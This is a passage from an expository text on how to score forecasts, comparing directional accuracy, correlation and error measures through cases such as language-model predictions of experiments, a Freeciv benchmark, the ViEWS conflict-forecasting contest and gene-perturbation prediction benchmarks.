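Always answering "positive" would be right 84 times, while the forecasts are right 80 times. The forecasts still contain information, because 30% of the interventions with a negative forecast do harm, compared with 14% of the others.

Whether this information is useful depends on how much a harmful intervention loses compared with what a helpful one gains. Suppose each helpful intervention gains one unit and each harmful one loses L units. Dropping the ten interventions with a negative forecast avoids a loss of 3L units but gives up a gain of 7, so it is worthwhile if L is above about 2.3. Keeping the other 90 gains 77 units and loses 13L, so it is worthwhile if L is below about 5.9. It is therefore best to follow the forecasts if L is between these values, to run every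 intervention if L is lower, and to run none if it is higher.

*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for this kind of evaluation, using decisions with two possible states of the world and two possible actions. It also discusses the Kuipers score, the share of positive cases that the forecaster called positive minus the share of negative cases called positive. In the example, this is 77/84 − 13/16, or 0.10. A forecaster who always gives the same answer scores zero, whereas the test statistic is undefined in that case.

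### Whether a study will find anything

A research team with a limited budget may want to know whether a proposed study will produce a statistically significant result. Significance accuracy directly measures how well forecasts answer this question, but the answer depends as much on the sample size as on the intervention.

Suppose an intervention raises an outcome by exactly 0.2 standard deviations, and a study compares equal-sized treatment and control groups. The third column of the table gives the study's power, the chance that it finds a significant effect.

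| People per group | Standard error (SD) | Power | Accuracy of the better fixed answer | Agreement between two exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 29% | 71% | 59% |
| 200 | 0.100 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 393 | 0.071 | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The effect is the same in every row, but the better answer is "not significant" in the first and "significant" in the others. A forecaster who looked only at the sample size could score well without knowing anything about the intervention.

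The fourth column also gives the best score anyone could expect, even if they knew the true effect. With 200 people per group, someone who knew it would do hardly better than a coin toss, because the estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of the cut-off. At 80% power, that person would score 80%, the same as someone who always answers "significant".

If a study has a 0.8 probability of finding a significant effect, an exact replication would agree with it about significance only 68% of the time. Both studies find a significant effect with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both fail to with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A language model that correctly predicts significance in 75% of such studies would therefore be more accurate than a replication, but less accurate than always predicting a significant effect, which would be right 80% of the time.

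Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no recovers some of the information that an accuracy score loses. Suppose half of a set of studies have 95% power and half have 65%. "Significant" is the better answer for every study, so a forecaster who can tell the two groups apart has the same expected accuracy, 80%, as one who cannot. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), so lower is better. Its expected value is 0.16 if the forecaster gives every study a probability of 80%, but 0.1375 if the forecaster gives 95% to the first group and 65% to the second.

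### Language models and the direction of experimental results

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested direction on a large scale in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They collected 276 field experiments, which test interventions in real-life settings, from leading economics journals. Claude 3 Opus extracted the conclusions, and a manual check removed 377 that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the papers, leaving 1,261. For each conclusion, Claude also wrote one version with the direction reversed and another with no relationship. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then read a description of the experiment and picked one of the three versions.

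GPT-4o chose the true conclusion 78% of the time when it first reasoned about the decisive factors, and 75% of the time when it answered directly. Random guessing would get 33% right, but that baseline is too low. If nearly all the conclusions report some effect, ignoring the "no relationship" option and guessing between the other two would get about half of them right. Always picking the version in which the programme works as intended might do much better. A better baseline for the 78% is the share of conclusions that such a fixed rule gets right.

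Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times, and it usually gave the same answer. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Most of its mistakes were therefore systematic, so taking the majority of 20 answers would not remove them.

Accuracy was higher for papers from 2024 than for any earlier year, although the model's training data ended in October 2023. This is evidence against memorization, but economists often circulate their results for years before a journal publishes them, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Chen and colleagues also removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". The 78% therefore does not measure whether GPT-4o could have predicted the size of an effect.

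Zhu and colleagues simulated group decisions about foreign policy in six combinations of task and group structure. Five of the six effects had the same sign as in the human groups, but only four matched in both sign and statistical significance.

Of the two mismatches, only the second would mislead a researcher about the direction of the effect. The first came from a task in which participants judged whether another country had caused a harmful military incident on purpose. When groups of equals discussed it, the number of deaths significantly affected the human groups. Its effect on the simulated groups had the same sign but was not significant. The second came from a task testing whether people value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. In groups with a leader, the human effect was positive but not significant, and the simulated effect was significantly negative.

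Predicting the correct sign for five out of six effects is weak evidence of skill, because coin flips would match at least five signs 11% of the time. At least four of the six human effects were positive, and the tasks came from well-known research on biases, so always predicting the expected bias would also have done well.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulations could predict which people respond most to a treatment. Across 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic, the human and simulated results agreed on significance in 91 (84%), and in all 91 neither result was significant. The human data had six significant results and the simulations had eleven, with no overlap. Answering "not significant" every time would have matched the human results in 102 cases (94%). By the Pesaran–Timmermann formula, agreement by chance would be 85%, so the simulations did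 slightly worse than chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the lack of shared significant results that this part of their study does not support using simulations to predict who responds.

Whether a simulated effect is classified as significant also depends on how many participants the researcher simulates. Adding participants narrows the confidence interval, so an effect can become significant without getting larger.

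### The right sign with a larger error than no forecast

The strategy game Freeciv allows a more precise comparison of direction and error, because researchers can replay the same game with and without a change. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved games between computer-controlled civilizations, made one edit, such as adding money to a treasury or destroying a city, and continued each game with and without the edit. The difference between the two versions is the edit's effect. Language models read a history of the game and forecast quantities such as population or the number of military units, also with and without the edit. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives the predicted effect.

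Write d for an actual effect and d̂ for the predicted one. Li and colleagues call their error measure Capture:

Capture = 1 − Σ |d̂ − d| / Σ |d|

This skill score compares a forecast's absolute error with that of always predicting no effect, which scores 0. The table gives results for some of the eleven models in the main setting, where the models could see all civilizations. The last row shows GPT-5.6 Sol again, this time with a manual on the game and tools for calculation.

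| Forecaster | Right sign | Capture | Share of right-sign forecasts more than twice the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | −0.08 | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | −0.61 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | −0.60 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | −0.25 | 22% |
| Sol with manual and tools | 76% | 0.13 | 8% |

All eleven models had a negative Capture in this setting, although ten predicted the sign correctly more often than the 50% expected by chance. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra at 43%, gave no answer to many questions, and Li and colleagues counted those as wrong. When it predicted an effect, it was right 64% of the time.

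Directional accuracy is a poor guide to error here. Claude Opus 5 and Gemma 4 31B predicted the direction of effects almost equally well, but Gemma's errors were 61% larger than those of a forecaster who predicts no effect, while Claude's were only 8% larger. GLM-5.3 predicted direction less well than Gemma but had much smaller errors.

A forecast of more than twice the true effect has a larger error than a forecast of zero, even though its sign is right. The models reacted too strongly to almost any edit. Gemma changed its forecasts by 0.38 units on average after real edits and by 0.30 after placebo edits, which were very small or irrelevant to the outcome. Random differences between two runs of the same game limit Capture to a maximum of about 0.39, but they cannot push it below zero for someone who predicts no effect.

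Li and colleagues point out that multiplying every prediction by the same number would not fix the sizes, because some are too large and others too small. It could still bring Capture above zero. If a forecaster shrinks all predictions far enough, each one with the right sign lowers the total error, compared with forecasting zero, by its shrunken size, and each one with the wrong sign raises it by its shrunken size. The shrunken forecasts therefore beat the zero forecast if the sizes of those with the right sign add up to more than the sizes of those with the wrong sign. Directional accuracy counts the predictions in each group but ignores their sizes, so it doesn't show whether this condition holds.

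With the manual and tools, Sol predicted no effect in 59 of 176 cases, and Li and colleagues excluded those cases when they calculated the share of forecasts with the right sign. Part of Sol's lead on direction may therefore come from predicting no effect in difficult cases.

### The ViEWS contest

Measures of error and direction can give very different results, but a score that combines them can still favor a forecast that always predicts no change. Such a forecast came first in a contest in forecasting armed conflict whose organizers used a combined score.

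The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS) publishes monthly forecasts of political violence. Its contest asked researchers to predict changes in the number of people killed in state-based conflicts in Africa, two to seven months ahead. The target was the change in log(monthly deaths + 1) between the latest month with data and the forecast month. A positive value means the conflict escalated, and a negative value means it calmed down. Escalation and de-escalation have very different implications for a government or an aid agency, so the organizers introduced a measure that takes the sign into account.

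They called it targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation, or TADDA. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, give its formula, which for a forecast f and a target t is

TADDA = |f − t| + penalty

The penalty is |f| − ε if the forecast f and the target t lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band from −ε to ε, and zero otherwise. The organizers set ε to 0.048, which corresponds to a 5% change in deaths. Suppose someone forecasts an increase of 0.5 and the target is −0.3. The absolute error is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.452, which add up to a score of about 1.25. A forecast of no change would have scored 0.3.

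No entry had a better average TADDA than the no-change forecast. The organizers concluded that the score appeared to "overly favor the simple no-change model". The independent scoring committee relied mainly on mean squared error, which the contest's announcement had specified.

Bracher and colleagues explain the result by working out which forecast has the lowest expected TADDA. A forecast inside the tolerance band never receives a penalty, so a forecaster needs to be fairly sure of the sign before predicting a value outside the band. The best forecast depends on π₊, the probability that the target is above ε, and π₋, the probability that it is below −ε. If neither is more than one half, the best forecast is the median, which then lies inside the band. If π₊ is above one half but no more than (1 + π₋)/2, the best forecast is exactly ε. If π₊ is above that threshold, the best forecast is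 greater than ε but usually less than the median. The same rules apply to decreases, with the signs reversed.

For example, a forecaster might give escalation a 60% chance and decline a 40% chance. The threshold is then 70%, so the best forecast is 0.048, no matter how large the escalation is likely to be.

Bracher and colleagues calculated expected scores for a forecaster who knows the exact distribution of a skewed target whose mean is 0.167 and median is 0.120. This forecaster is 62% sure that the target will be above the tolerance band.

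| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected TADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0.167) | 0.195 | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Median (0.120) | 0.192 | 0.062 | 0.207 |
| Best for TADDA (0.060) | 0.198 | 0.071 | 0.200 |
| No change (0) | 0.216 | 0.088 | 0.216 |

The no-change forecast is the worst of the four on absolute and squared error, but on TADDA it beats the true mean. The direction penalty alone reverses the order of the two forecasts in this example. Most entrants in the contest aimed for a low squared error, and so tried to forecast the mean.

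To check the explanation on real data, Bracher and colleagues built a simple model to make monthly forecasts for each country from January 2017 to December 2019. The model treats a country's death counts from the latest nine months as equally likely future values. They took two sets of forecasts from it, the means and the values with the lowest expected TADDA, and compared both with the ViEWS ensemble, which combines many models.

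| Forecasts | MSE | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| ViEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple model, means | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, tuned to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The ensemble's mean squared error was 30% lower than the no-change forecast's, but its TADDA was 3% higher. The tuned forecasts were the only ones in the table to beat the no-change forecast on TADDA, and they did so at every horizon from two to seven months. They used the same information as the means, so the improvement came from reporting different numbers.

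The direction penalty explains only part of the result. Bracher and colleagues found that 72% of the actual changes were exactly zero, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat on any measure based on absolute error. With some windows shorter than nine months, even the simple model's mean forecasts scored slightly better on TADDA than a forecast of no change, so an entry designed to minimize squared error could have won.

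TADDA gave forecasters a reason to avoid predicting a direction, even though the organizers wanted to know the direction. The tuned forecasts were exactly zero in 79% of cases, compared with 64% for the means. The organizers also had a variant that penalizes a forecast inside the tolerance band when the target falls outside it, but the penalty for a forecast of zero is only 0.048.

Bracher and colleagues suggest asking forecasters separately for a number, scored by squared or absolute error, and for the probability that deaths will increase, scored by the Brier score. A forecaster who thinks deaths have a 60% chance of increasing could then say so without exaggerating or hiding the expected change.

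## Whether a good score shows knowledge beyond the average

Supporters of error measures are right that a forecaster can get a high correlation by knowing only what the cases have in common. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster can tell one case from another. Supporters of correlation can argue that it does, unlike a small error, because a constant forecast can have a small error but has no correlation with the targets.

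### Reversing the sign of half the effects

The sign of an effect depends on which outcome the researcher records. A reminder that raises the share of vaccinated people by 3 points also lowers the share of unvaccinated people by 3 points, so the researcher could record its effect as 3 or −3. In an experiment that compares two messages, the sign depends on which message's result the researcher subtracts from the other's, and often neither choice is more natural.

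Forecaster C ranked the eight campaigns in exactly the wrong order, and its forecasts had a Pearson correlation of −1 with the true effects. Suppose the researcher records the effect of every second campaign as a change in the share of unvaccinated people, which reverses its sign. The true effects become 1.0, −2.0, 2.6, −2.9, 3.1, −3.4, 4.0 and −5.0, and C's forecasts become 3.20, −3.10, 3.04, −3.01, 2.99, −2.96, 2.90 and −2.80. The constant baseline A now alternates between 3 and −3.

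| Measure | C, original signs | C, half reversed | A, half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (points) | 0.9625 | 0.9625 | 0.875 |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Spearman correlation | −1 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| R-squared | −0.21 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With the original signs, subtracting the averages in the Pearson formula removes the 3 points that all the campaigns share. After the reversal, both averages are close to zero, so subtracting them removes almost nothing, and C gets credit for predicting that some effects are near 3 and the others near −3. Reversing a different set of four campaigns would give a correlation between 0.92 and 0.97.

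R-squared also jumps, even though it is based on error, because the targets' mean is now −0.3, a poor forecast for every campaign. C's MSE is still 21% higher than that of A, which follows the signs. Scoring error against a baseline therefore helps only if the baseline accounts for everything the cases share.

The researcher can avoid the problem by recording all effects in the same direction, for example as intervention minus control. When two messages have no natural order, A's score, calculated with the same signs, shows how high a correlation the common size and sign alone can produce.

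### Pooling groups with different averages

Suppose the health department also forecasts eight campaigns that pay people to get vaccinated. Their effects have the same spread as those of the reminders but a higher average. The next table shows the Pearson correlation over all 16 campaigns for two forecasters. One predicts the group average for every campaign. The other also gets both averages right but, like C, slightly reverses the order within each group.

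| Gap between the group averages (points) | Group averages only | Reversed within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Neither forecaster can pick the better of two reminders. The pooled correlation is high because the covariance over all cases is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance between the group averages. With a gap of 4 points, the between-group covariance is 4 squared points, and the reversed order subtracts only 0.13. The sign reversal worked the same way, by creating one group near 3 and another near −3.

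One remedy is to subtract each group's average from its forecasts and targets before pooling them. Another is to calculate a correlation within each group and average the results. The first gives more weight to groups with widely spread effects, while the second counts a small group as much as a large one. A correlation from a single small group is also unreliable. With eight independent cases and no real relationship, its standard deviation is about 0.38.

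It is still useful to know that payments work better than reminders. The pooled correlation is useful to a department choosing between the two types, while the correlation among reminders is useful to one that has already chosen reminders. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 came from effects pooled over 70 survey experiments, so it mixes knowledge of differences between types with knowledge of differences within them. The correlations for experts and online workers in the button-pressing study came from treatments within one experiment, all scored in the same direction, so neither problem affects them.

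### Predicting how a cell responds to a genetic change

Biologists have long disputed this issue, and their data allow a closer look at it. Cells copy active genes into RNA, so researchers can sequence the RNA to measure how active each of several thousand genes is, which is called the gene's expression. They can also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb a gene (make it more or less active) and then measure how the expression of all the other genes changes. There are far too many possible perturbations to test them all, so researchers train models to predict the results of untested ones.

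Each forecast is a list of thousands of numbers, one per gene. The usual scores compare this list with the measured one for a single perturbation, then average over perturbations. The expression of a gene after a perturbation has four parts:

expression = level in untreated cells + change common to all perturbations + change specific to this one + noise

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, use a version of this formula with extra terms for pairs of genes and for cell types. Only the third part distinguishes one perturbation from another. The first part varies widely between genes, so a model that copies the untreated cells has a high correlation with the measured expression. In their benchmark of 13 methods on 25 datasets, this correlation was above 0.95 for most datasets and highest where the perturbations had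 the smallest effects.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task. The first test used an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the effects of the other pairs. An additive baseline predicted each pair's effect by summing the changes that its two genes caused separately. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline, and measuring correlation instead led to the same overall conclusion.

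This may be because, for most genes, three models predicted the same value for every perturbation, and the predictions of two others varied much less than the real results.

The second test used single genes whose perturbation the models had never seen. The baseline always predicted the average expression over the training perturbations, and no deep model consistently beat it. But a simple linear model that had also learned from a separate perturbation experiment consistently beat all the others, so the deep models had missed information beyond the average.

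Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to check the code, so poor handling of the models is an unlikely explanation. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of the drug company Pfizer also found a simple baseline that beat the best deep models.

### The change that all perturbations share

Developers had reported good scores for some of these models. Many of the scores were correlations of changes, which subtract the expression c in untreated control cells from both lists:

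r(f − c, t − c), calculated across genes

This removes the first part of the formula but leaves the change common to all perturbations, which can be large. In one dataset analyzed in *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025), 46% of the perturbed cells were in the growth phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of the control cells. Many different perturbations damage these cells' chromosomes, and the cells stop dividing in response. A model that has learned only this response can predict part of the change for almost any perturbation.

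Viñas Torné and colleagues measured the common change in ten datasets by how closely the change after each perturbation pointed in the same direction as the average change. The models scored higher on datasets where the directions were more alike. The correlation between this measure and the score was 0.91 for the foundation model scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS, which uses a network of known gene relationships. Ten datasets are few, but correlations this high suggest that the scores depended mainly on the dataset. For the effects of perturbing single genes not seen in training, the average of all perturbed cells was a better prediction than those of all three models in the comparison on every dataset.

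Their remedy is to subtract the average m of the perturbed cells instead of the control cells:

r(f − m, t − m)

A forecast of the average is then zero for every gene and has no correlation. All the models scored low on this measure for unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. The models also barely beat a forecast of the average in a test of whether each forecast was closer to the result of its own perturbation than to the results of others. There were still some signs of real knowledge. When scGPT's forecasts were used to rank perturbations by their risk of making chromosomes unstable, one that does so came above one that doesn't 73% of the time.

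Error is the same whichever reference m the analyst subtracts, because (f − m) − (t − m) = f − t. So root-mean-square error did not rise and fall with the common change as correlation did, and Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that it may be the more robust measure. But the average forecast had about the same root-mean-square error as the models, so this measure did not separate them either.

### A few changed genes among thousands

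*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why error also favours the average. Most perturbations change only a small share of the genes, and an ordinary MSE weights all genes equally. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each gene. A forecast of no specific change misses all ten changes but adds no noise of its own, while a repeat of the experiment captures them with as much noise as the original.

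| Forecast | MSE over all 1,000 genes | MSE over the ten changed genes |
|---|---|---|
| No specific change | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Repeat of the experiment | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Over all genes, the repeat scores worse than a forecast that contains no information about this perturbation. Mejia and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They randomly split the cells that had received each perturbation into two halves and used one half to predict the other. They use this duplicate to estimate the best performance a model could realistically achieve. In a dataset with only 32 cells in each half, the duplicate had a higher MSE than both the average forecast and the control cells.

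They also generated 10,000 artificial datasets, varying how far untreated cells differed from all perturbed cells. The larger this difference, the better the average forecast did on the correlation of changes from control (r = 0.54). When they added or removed the difference in two real datasets, the relation was slightly stronger, at 0.63 and 0.58. In the simulations, the difference had almost no relation to the average forecast's MSE (0.04), which agrees with the *Systema* results. The average forecast therefore does well on correlation because perturbed cells share a common change, and on MSE because so few genes respond.

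Their solution is a weighted error for each perturbation:

weighted MSE = Σ w (f − t)², where the weights w sum to 1

A gene gets a high weight if its expression after this perturbation differs clearly from its expression after the others. To calculate the weights, they take the absolute t-statistic for this difference, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, square it, and divide by the total. A weighted R-squared compares the changes from the average perturbation, d = t − m, with the predicted ones, d̂ = f − m:

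weighted R-squared = 1 − Σ w (d − d̂)² / Σ w (d − d̄)²

Here d̄ is the weighted average of d. If a model forecasts the average, every d̂ is zero and the numerator is Σ w d². The denominator is Σ w d² − d̄², which is never larger than the numerator, so a model that forecasts the average always scores zero or less. With these weights, the duplicate scored highest, as it should.

The weights also improved training. GEARS had a median weighted R-squared of −0.068 on pairs of genes when trained to minimize ordinary MSE, and 0.555 when trained to minimize the weighted version. An unweighted correlation over the changed genes also rose, so the improvement did not come only from training and testing on the same measure. But pairs were the easier task, because the training data included the effect of each gene in the pair. For unseen genes the gain was smaller, and the retrained model beat the average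 forecast only when tested on just the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes.

The weighting barely penalizes a model for wrongly predicting changes in genes that did not respond, because the weights come from the actual result and those genes get little weight. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, object similarly to scores that use only the most changed genes, because those genes include no negative examples. They also point out that subtracting the average perturbation makes a correlation harder to interpret and leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be.

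### Where the gene dispute stands

Miller and colleagues (2025) give the main defence of the deep models in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They used 14 datasets to test how well 13 measures separate a forecast known to be good, based on a duplicate of the experiment, from forecasts known to be uninformative. MSE and the correlation of changes from control often failed, while weighted and rank-based measures passed. On the measures that passed, deep models beat the average, the control cells and linear baselines.

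This is a reasonable way to choose a measure because it doesn't depend on which model wins. But it doesn't determine how much weight each gene should have, which can matter a great deal. In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) scored six forecasts of how cells respond to drugs whose chemical structures the models had not seen. They used two weighted squared errors. One gives more weight to genes that vary little, and the other, the official measure of a prediction contest, follows the weights of Mejia and colleagues.

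| Forecast | Error, stable genes weighted (rank) | Error, changed genes weighted (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network with data on similar drugs | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average of the most similar drugs | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model, chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model, structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
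| Average of all training drugs | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.2, so Bisht and Agarwal overstate the difference when they describe the second as almost the reverse of the first. Still, the winner under one measure comes fifth under the other. The average of all the drugs comes fifth or last in both columns. The choice of weights therefore decides which model looks best, but under either set of weights most of the models contain a little information beyond the average. Even the best model's error is only 8% lower than the average's under the contest's measure and 5% lower under the other.

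*Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the models, using an ordinary, unweighted error. The researchers tested more than 600 models for GenBio AI, a company that develops foundation models for biology. They also found no clear advantage over simple baselines on the gene-pair experiment that earlier critics had used. But they also tested models on a dataset with four cell lines and about 2,000 perturbations in each. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between the error of the average forecast and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

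The simple method behind that result predicted the effect of perturbing a gene by averaging the measured effects of perturbing similar genes. Its performance depended mainly on the data used to measure similarity, and a network of known protein interactions worked best. Foundation models trained on gene expression did less well, although some clearly beat a basic statistical summary of the control cells. For drugs, no model convincingly beat the simple baselines at predicting the size of the changes, but some did at predicting which genes would change significantly.

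Gao (2026) renewed the criticism in *The Delta Gap*. On 509 unseen perturbations, GEARS forecasts had a correlation of 0.977 with measured expression but only 0.076 with the changes from control. Forecasting the average change every time gave correlations of 0.986 and 0.267. Gao then trained the model to match the changes and combined its forecasts with the measured effects of similar perturbations. This raised the correlation with the changes to 0.261, still no better than the average change. The combined forecasts did better on direction, however, getting it right for 77% of the changes, compared with 57% for the average change.

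Two features of the study limit its conclusions. Gao used only 30 cells per perturbation because of limited computer memory, which makes the measured changes noisy. Gao also still measured the changes from control cells, so forecasts can get credit for predicting the change that all perturbations share, which is how the average change scores 0.267. This credit may also explain part of the correlations of 0.6 to 0.75 that developers of newer models report. Gao attributes those correlations to different training goals and definitions of the measure.

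Both sides now accept that shared changes inflate the correlation of changes from control, and both have found methods that beat the average forecast. They still disagree about whether foundation models trained on large collections of cells add much. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* that existing foundation models often do not outperform simpler approaches. Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *PerturBench* that simpler designs were generally competitive, and they recommend rank measures alongside root-mean-square error. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, foundation models again pulled their forecasts toward the average. Another model, PerturbNet, was much better than the rest at identifying the genes that changed most, with an average overlap of 56%.

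### Simulated respondents in 62 countries

The same question arises when language models simulate survey respondents. Researchers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with those of real people, because this doesn't require an experiment. But a person's answer depends mostly on things that an intervention doesn't change, such as their country and political views. A simulation can account for these correctly and still get the effect of the intervention wrong.

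Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how closely a model's statistical realism is related to its ability to estimate treatment effects. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 interventions about climate change, or none. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees people planted through a work task, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each person's answers from their profile and the text of any intervention they saw. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two regressions to the human data.

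| Mean absolute error (points) | Language models | Regressions | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 1.07 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The problem in the second row could hardly have been detected from the first. Suppose a forecaster's root-mean-square error on individual answers is 30 points when the forecasts include a true effect of 3 points. Leaving the effect out would raise the error only to √(30² + 3²) = 30.15. Conversely, a forecaster who puts every answer 20 points too high, with and without the intervention, would have a large error on answers but none on the effect, because the mistake cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other.

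The regressions had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from human answers. The measured effects are also noisy, since the average country had only about 80 people per condition. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 80 has a standard error of about 4 points. Even a forecaster who knew the true effects would be off by around 3 points, so the language models' avoidable error may well have been more than 2.1 times that of the regressions.

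Checking a prompt's error on answers can also lead researchers to choose the wrong prompt. Li and Ji compared several prompts on people from the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The prompt with the lowest error on answers added the real answers of six similar people. When they used it on the whole experiment, the error on treatment effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This happened even though the six people came from the same condition as the simulated person, so the prompts for treated people contained real answers from the treatment group.

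Another prompt instructed the model to reason first about the person's values, beliefs and sense of duty. It lowered the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but its results on individual answers were mixed, so those results alone gave no consistent reason to choose it.

Accuracy on answers also did not show where the effects were reliable. Across countries, the rank correlation between errors on answers and errors on effects was 0.10. Li and Ji also found no consistent relation in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. All three experiments were about climate change, and the models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The size of the gap may therefore not carry over to other topics or newer models, although the arithmetic behind it does not depend on the model.

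To test whether the models used the content of an intervention, Li and Ji rewrote three texts to argue the opposite. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but its predicted effects on tree planting showed no consistent pattern. For a message about scientific consensus, removing the persuasive content raised the predicted effect by 3.5 points, and reversing it lowered the effect by only 1.3 points.

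The prompt with the smallest error on effects did not fix this. Among real people, the interventions that strengthened belief most were no better than the others at getting trees planted, with a correlation of −0.03 between the two sets of effects. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation with that prompt, the correlation was 0.82, so the model must have got the pattern across interventions wrong for at least one outcome. Its error could still be small because the error on effects is an absolute error, which stays low if the model predicts roughly the same modest effect for every intervention.

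## Whether a poor correlation shows lack of skill

A forecaster can score well by knowing only the average, and might also score badly despite having skill. People who favor error measures say correlation is unfair when outcomes barely differ, because nobody can rank nearly identical cases. People who favor correlation reply that everyone's errors are small in that situation, so only the order can distinguish forecasters.

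In DellaVigna and Pope's button-pressing experiment, the average scores lay close together but were well measured, so noise would have lowered a perfect forecaster's correlation by only about 0.02. The typical expert's correlation of 0.45 therefore reflected how much the expert knew. A low correlation is much harder to interpret when the differences between outcomes are small compared with the noise in measuring them.

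### The best score a perfect forecaster can expect

Suppose the true effects of some campaigns have a standard deviation s, and a trial measures each with a standard error e. The measured effects then have a variance of s² + e². A forecaster who knew every true effect could expect a correlation with the measured ones of

highest expected r = s / √(s² + e²)

Statisticians call the square of this number the reliability of the measurements, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences. With s and e both equal to 1 point, the reliability is 0.5 and the noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, is about 0.71. Other forecasters' correlations shrink by the same factor, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35.

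The same noise limits how low MAE can go. If the noise is normally distributed, even the perfect forecaster misses the measured effects by 0.8 standard errors on average. In the next table, the true effects are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Standard error (points) | Highest expected r | Perfect forecaster's MAE | Constant baseline's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
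| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 1.78 |

Noise is therefore a poor reason to prefer absolute error to correlation. In the last row, perfect knowledge reduces the baseline's MAE by only 11%, which looks no more impressive than a correlation of 0.45.

An exact repeat of the trial would correlate less well with the original results than a perfect forecast would, because the repeat has noise of its own. With a standard error of 1 point, two trials would correlate at only 0.5. The duplicate experiments that gene researchers use as a benchmark therefore underestimate the highest correlation a forecast could achieve.

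In a megastudy, part of the noise affects error but not correlation. Each effect is the difference between one treatment group and the same control group, so chance error in the control group's average shifts all the effects equally. With equal group sizes, half of each squared standard error comes from the control group. If the standard error is 1 point, the highest expected correlation within that megastudy is 0.82 instead of 0.71, while the lowest expected MAE is still 0.80 on average over many such trials.

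Comparing forecasters on the same targets avoids part of the problem, because noise lowers all their correlations by the same factor. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, for example, language models were better than experts and lay people at judging how large such correlations typically are, but worse than the averaged judgments of either group at identifying which were stronger. The targets were equally noisy for everyone, so noise cannot explain why the models did relatively worse on order than on size.

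### Dividing by the reliability

Charles Spearman published a correction for noise in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of forecasts × reliability of targets)

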